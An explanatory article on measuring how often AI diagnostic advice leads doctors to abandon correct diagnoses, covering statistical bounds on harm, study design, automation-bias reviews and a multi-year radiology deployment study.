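When separate groups of doctors work with and without advice, no doctor reads the same image twice. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but researchers need more doctors because the groups may differ in skill. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. In 124 trials, individuals were randomly assigned to work either with or without advice throughout. In another 65, people worked under both conditions in a randomly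 assigned order. In 21, everyone worked first without advice and then with it, with no randomisation.

### One average gain, many possible numbers of people harmed

Suppose one group of doctors is right in 75% of cases without AI and a comparable group is right in 84% with it. All three rows of this table fit those results.

| Per 100 patients | Right both ways | Lost with AI | Recovered with AI | Wrong both ways |
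|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest losses | 75 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| In between | 67 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Most losses | 59 | 16 | 25 | 0 |

The AI might have cost nobody a correct diagnosis, or it might have cost 16 patients in every 100 one. More patients would not settle it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves this for treatments in general: except in extreme cases, the share of people a treatment harms can't be calculated from average outcomes, however large the trial. It is possible to calculate the limits within which the share must lie. For diagnoses, they are

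fewest harmed = the larger of (0, unaided accuracy − assisted accuracy)

most harmed = the smaller of (unaided accuracy, 1 − assisted accuracy)

The upper limit holds because the number of patients the AI harms can't exceed the number doctors would have diagnosed correctly alone, or the number they diagnose wrongly with the AI.

Researchers can narrow the limits by calculating them within subgroups and adding up the results. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right is especially useful. If it was right in 90 of the 100 cases, researchers would calculate the limits separately for those 90 and the other 10.

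| | Cases | Right unaided | Right with AI | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90 | 69 | 81 | 0 | 9 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 84 | 3 | 15 |

The AI must now have harmed at least three patients, although the average gain is still nine points. One more assumption gives an exact number. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "contrarian" if the doctor disagrees with the AI after seeing its advice but would have agreed without seeing it. If there are two possible diagnoses and no decision is contrarian, correct advice never harms anyone and wrong advice never helps, so the AI harmed exactly three patients. Separate groups can then measure how many correct diagnoses wrong advice overturned, without noise from rereading, although they can't show which patients were affected. The assumption is reasonable for most doctors, but not for one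 who distrusts the AI enough to react against it.

The limits are also narrower when many doctors in each group read the same images. In Alberdi and colleagues' older mammography experiment, readers without prompts recalled 46% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, and readers with prompts recalled 21%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, which is doubtful, at least 25% of those readings must have been wrong because of the software. In a trial such as MASAI, by contrast, each woman's mammogram is read either with AI or without it, not both.

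Asking doctors what they would have decided alone is not a reliable way to measure the AI's effect. Lehner and Yeo expect experts who review an AI-related error to believe they would never have made it themselves, because of hindsight and overconfidence. That would exaggerate the AI's harm. In the knee experiment, all 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, understating its harm.

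### Estimating harm before anyone uses the system

Straitouri and colleagues study systems that make the expert choose from a shortened list of answers. They estimate counterfactual harm from the answers people give on their own. For their simplest estimate, they assume that a person who would choose the correct answer from a list would also choose it from a shorter version that includes it. No experiment can confirm this assumption, because the same person cannot make both choices at the same moment.

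Researchers can test a weaker assumption, which is that people choosing from the shorter list are right at least as often, on average, as people choosing from the longer one. The comparison is between images with the same features and the same right answer. Some people could still lose a correct answer that was on the shorter list, as long as at least as many others gained one. This assumption gives a range instead of a single number.

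Suppose an expert working alone is right in 77 of 100 cases. The system's list of possible answers omits the right one in five cases, including two she would have got right alone, so the system harms at least those two. In another 20 cases, she was wrong alone but the list includes the right answer. In theory, the system could correct all 20 while making her wrong in 20 others she would have got right, so it could harm up to 22 cases. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range between these limits is often wide.

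Designers can keep harm below a chosen ceiling by testing different list lengths on a sample of cases with known answers and retaining only those for which the estimated harm, plus a small allowance for sample size, is low enough. With a ceiling of 1%, the sample needs at least 99 cases even if the system harms none of them. In tests with distorted photographs of everyday objects, the settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% ceiling. Nobody has shown how large this trade-off between accuracy and harm is for medical images.

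*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) adds a second target for recovering answers the person had missed. In a crowdsourcing task, a stricter recovery target led people to recover more right answers. A hospital could use two such targets to state how many correct diagnoses it would accept losing in order to recover a given number of missed ones, which it could not do with a single accuracy figure.

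### Standards, samples and cut-offs

All these calculations depend on the reference standard being correct. When an expert panel sets that standard, some of the AI's apparent errors may be the panel's. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), pathologists agreed with a panel of three experts in only 75.3% of 6,900 readings. In one of Bänfer and colleagues' cases, three experts put the share of PD-L1 cells at 60%, but 48% of the participants put it below 50%. Such wide disagreement does not show that the panel was wrong, but it makes it hard to call every participant who answered below 50% mistaken.

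Errors in the panel's verdicts distort the count of harmful switches most when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI disagrees with the panel in 3% of cases, and in two-thirds of those the AI is right and the panel is wrong. A doctor who first agreed with the panel and then switches to the AI's correct answer has improved her diagnosis, but the study counts the switch as harmful.

The share of patients who have the disease can determine whether AI advice raises or lowers average accuracy. Suppose an AI lowers sensitivity by five percentage points and raises specificity by two. In an experiment where half the patients have cancer, average accuracy falls by 1.5 points. In a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have it, accuracy rises by almost two points, even though the AI's effects on sensitivity and specificity are the same. A study therefore needs to report the changes for healthy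 and diseased patients separately.

An experiment with many cases near its cut-off will also record more switches, even if the AI has no more influence on its readers. In Bänfer and colleagues' study, pathologists looking at the same slides contradicted themselves twice as often at a 50% cut-off as at a 1% cut-off.

### Why the best readers seem to get worse

Several studies have examined whether AI helps weak readers and harms strong ones. If researchers use the same unaided readings to rank the readers and to measure their improvement, this pattern can appear even when AI has no such effect.

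Suppose 100 equally skilled readers each have a long-run accuracy of 80%, and each reads 50 images without AI. By chance alone, the top 20 will average about 88% and the bottom 20 about 72%. If all 100 then read 50 similar images with an AI that has no effect, both groups will average about 80%, because their first scores differed only by chance. The AI will seem to have lowered the top group's accuracy by eight points and raised the bottom group's by the same amount.

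This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It also affects images that researchers call difficult because readers happened to do badly on them. It is the reason to be cautious about the results for the six best mammogram readers in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis.

Martin's solution is to measure a radiologist's skill on every patient except the one used to measure her improvement. An unlucky answer about one patient then can't make her look both unskilled and much improved. This works less well if her luck lasts a whole session. A tired radiologist may do badly on all her unaided cases, so her results on the other patients will also understate her skill. A separate skill test on another day would solve this if it had enough images to measure skill precisely.

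### Why one session may not predict later use

Doctors in most experiments use an AI for a few hours, but in a hospital they may use it for years. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish an AI's effects when a doctor first uses it from its effects after she gets used to it. The table gives invented accuracies for four comparable groups of doctors, all measured on the same day, a year after a hospital introduced an AI.

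| Use of the AI before today | AI available today | Accuracy today |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 80% |
| Never | Yes | 86% |
| Always | Yes | 83% |
| Always | No | 77% |

These figures give four effects:

- The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
- The habituation effect is the change due to having used it before: 83 − 86 = −3 points.
- The global effect compares constant use with no use: 83 − 80 = +3 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
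- The skilling effect is what earlier use does to a doctor's unaided judgement: 77 − 80 = −3 points.

A single-session experiment would measure a gain close to the six points, twice what the hospital gets after a year. It would also fail to detect that the doctors had become worse at working alone. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the advice stopped. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to search for and screen the papers, but one of the two researchers checked the details of every included trial.

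Even a measured decline in the benefit would not show whether harmful switches were becoming more or less common. Average accuracy could fall because doctors increasingly rely on the AI and make more harmful switches. It could fall by the same amount because doctors grow tired of the AI's false alarms and ignore it, making fewer harmful switches but also missing its corrections.

Switching the AI on and off at random from case to case does not solve the problem, because doctors then use it less than they would in practice. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors agree with the AI more often the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 points, the AI is right in 90% of cases, and the trial shows its advice on half of them. Agreement on the advised cases then rises by only 10 points. With constant use, doctors would follow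 the AI in another 10 of every 100 cases, gaining nine correct answers and losing one. The trial therefore understates the average benefit by eight points and the harm by one. Real doctors usually follow correct advice more readily than wrong advice, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. On any given date, researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost access and people who never had it. This design requires many doctors. In simulations of the same model, with the same 20-point increase in agreement, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with about 175 or more participants. With a five-point increase, it needed nearly 3,700, whereas the median trial in the review had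 89.

The AI may change as well. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use a trial of an old model to put limits on the effect of a new one. They run the new model on the old trial's patients and assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have. If the trial included two models, researchers can test this assumption on patients for whom one model was right and the other wrong. Better average outcomes with the model that was wrong would refute the assumption, but the opposite result would not prove it.

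Zhang and colleagues also assume that doctors trust a model more when it performs better on similar patients. If so, a better model makes fewer errors, but doctors are more likely to follow the ones it makes. A hospital that updates its AI therefore can't assume that doctors will keep following wrong advice at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested their method only in simulations. One optional assumption is that doctors behave as if there were no AI when the model defers to them. This may not hold, since Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments after a message saying the model had deferred.

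### What a study should report

Readers of a study can judge how many correct diagnoses an AI cost only if its authors publish more than average accuracy. At a minimum, they should report:

- how many diagnoses stayed right, stayed wrong, changed from right to wrong and changed from wrong to right, split by whether the AI was right and whether the patient had the disease. With separate groups, they should report accuracy with and without AI for the same subgroups.
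- for studies with two readings, the same counts from doctors who reread the images without AI, in comparable conditions
- the AI's accuracy alone on the same cases, how the researchers chose those cases, and how often the AI errs in ordinary practice
- who set the reference standard, how often they disagreed, and whether the results hold without the disputed cases
- the cut-off for each decision, chosen in advance, and the results at other plausible cut-offs
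- how many different doctors and images the harmful switches came from, with margins of error that allow for repeated readings by the same doctor or of the same image
- how the researchers measured skill and difficulty, if they compare strong and weak readers or easy and hard images
- which version of the AI they tested, how long the doctors had used it, and whether the number of harmful switches changed over time

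## Conditions under which experts give up a correct diagnosis

In the few experiments described so far that reported enough data to calculate the rate, wrong advice overturned about a quarter to a third of the correct diagnoses it contradicted. The large reviews of automation bias add less evidence than their size suggests, because most of their studies did not involve doctors reading medical images.

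### The experiments side by side

The table gives harmful switches as a share of all readings with AI, and as a share of only the readings where the expert had been right unaided and the AI was wrong. A dash means that the figure is unknown or that the study's design can't produce it.

| Task and readers | AI wrong in | Average effect of AI | Harmful switches, all readings with AI | Harmful switches, expert right and AI wrong |
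|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tumour cells, 28 people, mostly pathologists | – (poor on about half the images) | error 2.4 points smaller | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | – |
| Lung tissue, 8 pathologists | 2.3% | accuracy +8.5 points | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Larynx biopsies, 8 pathologists | about a third | cancers found +6.1 points | about 5 of 312, cancer slides only (1.6%) | – |
| Barrett's oesophagus, 22 endoscopists | 14.9% | accuracy +5.8 points | 20 of 1,034 (1.9%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
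| Eardrums, 13 doctors | 5% | accuracy +26 points | 13 of 1,300 (1.0%) | – |
| Knee MRI, 40 clinicians | 9.1% | accuracy +9.2 points | 132 of 8,000 (1.7%) | 132 of about 560 (24%) |
| Chest X-rays, 227 radiologists | – (gave probabilities) | error unchanged | – | – |
| Mammograms with invented advice, 27 radiologists | 24% (12 of 50) | – (no unaided readings) | – | – |

Experts gave up a correct diagnosis in 0.2% to 6.8% of all readings, but these rates depend heavily on how often the expert was right and the AI wrong. That happened in only 0.6% of readings in the lung trial, compared with about 7% in the Barrett's and knee experiments. In those readings, the experts gave up their diagnosis at fairly similar rates of 35%, 29% and 24%, respectively.

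Those three figures are the most comparable in the table, but they are rough. The lung figure is based on 34 readings, and all three include diagnoses that would have changed at a second reading without any advice. The changes in the opposite direction suggest that such inconsistency explains about half of the knee switches. If so, the knee figure falls from 24% to about 12%.

Experts may give up more correct diagnoses when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Readers found about 45% fewer of these unmarked cancers with the software than without it in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and 54% fewer in Alberdi and colleagues' older one. Both designs had weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect.

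It is also unclear whether experts follow wrong advice more readily when the AI is usually right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, treats it as established that people do this with automation in general. The evidence for doctors reading images is mixed. In the table, the most accurate AI had the highest rate of harmful switches when the expert was right and the AI wrong, but the knee AI was more accurate than the Barrett's one and had a lower rate. The three studies also differ in many other ways.

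### Where the 6–11% range comes from

The often-repeated range of 6–11% for harmful switches comes from the review by Goddard and colleagues. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the detailed figures. The review's search found 13,821 papers, and 74 studies qualified, many of them from aviation. Fourteen tested computer-aided detection on medical images, but none of those contributed to the range.

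In four studies of text-based systems, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of all cases. The rate was 6% in Friedman and colleagues' study of diagnostic programs, 7% and 8% (21 of 272 answers) in two others, and 11% in a fourth. In the fourth study, doctors looked up answers in electronic resources of their own choice, so no system was recommending a diagnosis.

With that denominator, a low rate can mean that clinicians gave up a large share of their correct answers. In the 7% study, they answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. If 7% of all their answers changed from right to wrong, they gave up nearly a quarter of the answers they originally had right. None of the four studies had a control group for these switches, some of which would have happened without the AI.

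Goddard also pooled four other studies that did compare people with and without wrong computer advice. Three involved electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth involved medication orders. People made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with the advice and 42% without it, a risk 1.26 times as high (95% interval 1.11 to 1.44). So the advice turned at least 12 of every 58 correct decisions, or about a fifth, into wrong ones. This estimate is a better comparison for image reading than the 6–11% range, because reading an ECG is more like reading a scan than answering a written question is.

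The computer-aided detection studies gave conflicting results. In four, wrong output lowered both sensitivity and specificity, while in another four the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Some found no automation bias. Goddard notes that studies rarely stated how often the system was wrong, so it is impossible to tell whether their users were unusually resistant to bad advice or seldom received any.

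Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research published from 1983 to 2015. Of the 890 papers they identified, 40 qualified, and only six of those came from health care, so at most six can concern doctors reading images. Few of the 40 reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The review is more useful for its idea that the bias depends on how hard the advice is to check.

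### When people with AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people using AI with people alone. To test for complementarity, it also compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine studies with different scoring systems. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The first figure may be too high, because they found signs that studies showing a gain over unaided people were more likely to be published.

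In the 164 of 370 results that involved images, people with AI did about as well as the better of people alone or AI alone, with a difference of +0.07 (interval −0.22 to +0.36). That is closer to complementarity than the overall result, but the images included satellite photographs and pictures of birds, and many participants were paid members of the public. The data include the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues and the colon experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, but Vaccaro and colleagues give no separate estimate for doctors reading medical images. They estimate the same difference, −0.23, for experts and non-experts.

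How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

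Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the same pattern can arise even if everyone judges this equally well. Suppose a task has two possible answers, people's errors are independent of the AI's, and people adopt the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements when it is right and 20% when it is wrong.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
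|---|---|---|---|
| Person is better | 80% | 70% | 82.2% |
| AI is better | 70% | 80% | 79.2% |

The people in both rows are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The second group falls short because it rejects half of the AI's corrections, which matters more when the AI offers more corrections.

The finding about relative skill is well supported for average performance. It also fits most of the medical experiments, where the AI was more accurate than the doctors and they did not match it even with its advice. But it can't show when experts give up correct diagnoses, because the meta-analysis contains only average scores.

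Newer reviews have not filled that gap. The clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in Sánchez's review comes from Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, in which nobody read without AI advice. Evidence is mixed on how three of the most studied conditions, time pressure, expertise and explanations, affect switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence significantly changed average performance.

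### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

A doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may defend it too stubbornly, but one who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders in two experiments and concluded that showing the AI's answer first made doctors more accurate.

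In the first experiment, 12 Italian radiologists judged 240 knee MRI exams with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half the exams they saw the AI's answer at once, and for the other half they gave a diagnosis first. Half of the exams in each group also had a heat map. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was about 80%. The next table gives the average accuracy of all 12 with AI, calculated from the results for more and less specialised readers.

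| | Own diagnosis first | AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85% | 84% |
| Answer and heat map | 78% | 85% |

Overall, accuracy was significantly higher when the AI's answer came first (p = 0.033), but without a heat map the order made almost no difference. The advantage comes from one condition, in which radiologists who had already made a diagnosis and then saw a heat map did slightly worse than they had unaided. Each condition covered a different set of 60 exams, so that set may have been harder.

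The second experiment found a much larger effect. Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with an AI that was right on 14. Among the 21 who gave their own diagnosis first, novices improved from 45% to 63% and experts from 66% to 68%. Among the 23 who saw the AI's answer first, novices scored 83% and experts 82%.

The AI-first novices' 83% is suspiciously high. They got 16.6 of the 20 ECGs right, so even if they were right on all 14 where the AI was correct, they must also have been right on 2.6 of the six where it was wrong, or 43%. Novices in the other group were right 45% of the time unaided. To reach 83%, the AI-first novices would have had to follow every correct answer and almost never be misled by a wrong one. They are at least as likely to have been stronger readers to begin with. Cabitza and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in expertise, but the AI-first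 readers never gave unaided diagnoses that could confirm this.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors become reluctant to change their minds once they have committed to a diagnosis, which fits the experts' gain of only two points. They also report that the AI changed about one decision in 20 on the knee exams and three in 20 on the ECGs, and that just under half of these changes led to a mistake. On the knee exams, these mistakes would make up roughly 2% of readings, close to the 1.7% in the Chinese knee experiment. On the ECGs, such a high share of mistakes is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, which imply that most changes were corrections.

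The evidence is mixed on whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Better evidence about switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one would be hard to collect, because when the AI's answer comes first, there is no unaided diagnosis to compare with the final one. Cabitza and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals regularly ask doctors for their own diagnosis first, even if the other order proves more accurate, so that hospitals can monitor how the AI affects doctors' judgement.

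### How hard the advice is to check

Researchers used to think that people relied too much on automation only when multitasking, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera found the same overreliance in single tasks. These typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's answer was hard to verify. They suggest that the mental effort of a decision matters more than the number of tasks.

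Ease of checking could explain some differences between kinds of AI error. A radiologist can check a box on a mammogram by looking at one place, but to check that an unmarked mammogram is healthy, she has to search all of it, which the software seemed to have done for her. Some marks are also easier to check than others. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the second readers were much better at dismissing false alarms on large calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, than on harmless masses.

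Experiments on prescribing partly support this. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when software was also checking, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the software was wrong. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the number of such errors. It also describes people who opened the information that would have exposed a mistake but still missed the mistake, so making checks easier may not be enough.

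Doctors may not notice that they have checked too little. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even in cases where their answer went from correct to incorrect. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

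Researchers have done little to test how the difficulty of checking AI advice affects doctors reading images. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis on the same image, with or without a tool that makes it quicker to check, such as an automatic measurement or an earlier scan placed alongside. Experiments that mark the image with heat maps or boxes come close, but the markings also make the advice more persuasive.

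### Feedback about past performance

If doctors accept too much wrong advice because they misjudge the AI, telling them how well it has performed might help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tried this with radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. In the first round, the radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Before the second round, the researchers told them how accurate the AI had been, and how accurate they had been alone and with its help. In the second round, the radiologists saw the AI's prediction from the start.

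The feedback did not significantly improve their accuracy with AI, which remained below that of the AI alone. They followed the AI more in the second round, but the order of presentation had also changed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback.

An overall score may also be the wrong kind of feedback, because it only helps a radiologist judge how much to trust the AI in general. To avoid harmful switches without losing helpful ones, she needs to know which predictions to doubt. She could learn that from feedback on individual cases if the AI's mistakes have something recognisable in common. None of the imaging experiments described here tested this.

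For other kinds of automation, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from exposing people to the automation's failures, training them about the bias or prompting them to verify its output. Goddard found one study in which training reduced the bias and another in which it had no effect. The evidence for feedback and training is mixed at best, and there is very little of it for image reading.

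### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

Doctors also have legal reasons to follow an AI or reject it. In a mock-jury study published in *Nature Health* in 2026, nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read a scan only after an AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make her own diagnosis first, although this means reading every scan twice.

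The study measured how people assign blame, not how radiologists behave. Fear of blame could make a radiologist accept a flag she thinks is wrong, since rejecting it may look worse if disease turns up later. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment expected to react this way. Accepting such flags would produce harmful switches in healthy patients but also prevent some missed disease. None of the experiments described here varied the legal risk and counted the switches, so the effect of legal risk on switching is untested.

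### Five years of AI in a hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists through years of ordinary work, whereas most experiments last a few hours. Between 2019 and 2022, a US hospital system introduced an AI at eight sites to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map.

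Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and in 84% of cases where it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they became more willing to accept any flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open. A hypothetical example shows why the rejection rate isn't enough to distinguish between them. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags are right and 15 are wrong.

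| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Second year, with more deference | 7 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Radiologists reject 12 flags in both versions of the second year. If they have learned, almost all the flags they reject are wrong. If they have become more deferential, they accept more than three times as many wrong flags as in the first year, but make fewer errors in total because they miss fewer clots. Deference can therefore raise average accuracy while more patients receive blood thinners they don't need.

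Whether a rejection rate of 12% is too low depends on how often the flags are wrong. In pooled studies, similar AIs had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. If this AI performed the same way and 20% of patients had a clot, about 39% of its flags would be false. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of the flags would then accept most of the false ones. If only 10% of the flags were false, rejecting 12% could be close to ideal.

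How radiologists used the system does not settle the question either. Those who opened about a quarter of the alerts for a closer look agreed with 91% of flags, while those who opened very few and those who opened many each agreed with 81%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who opened very few bypassed the AI, and that those who opened many examined its flags critically. Some radiologists still rejected half of all flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

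Follow-up scans are a poor substitute for a reference standard. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, neither found a clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced, but they are too blunt a measure to reveal a modest rise in missed clots or unnecessary treatment. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also stayed at 3.6 hours, while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. For scans with a clot, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more careful review. But this measure includes waiting time, so it can't show how long anyone looked at the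 images.

The study provides good evidence that radiologists' response to an AI changes over the first year or two, but no one has tested whether long use makes harmful switches more common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. An expert panel could also reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output, to determine which flags were correct. If radiologists had learned, they would accept many more of the correct flags over time but few more of the wrong ones. If they had only become more deferential, they would accept many more of both.
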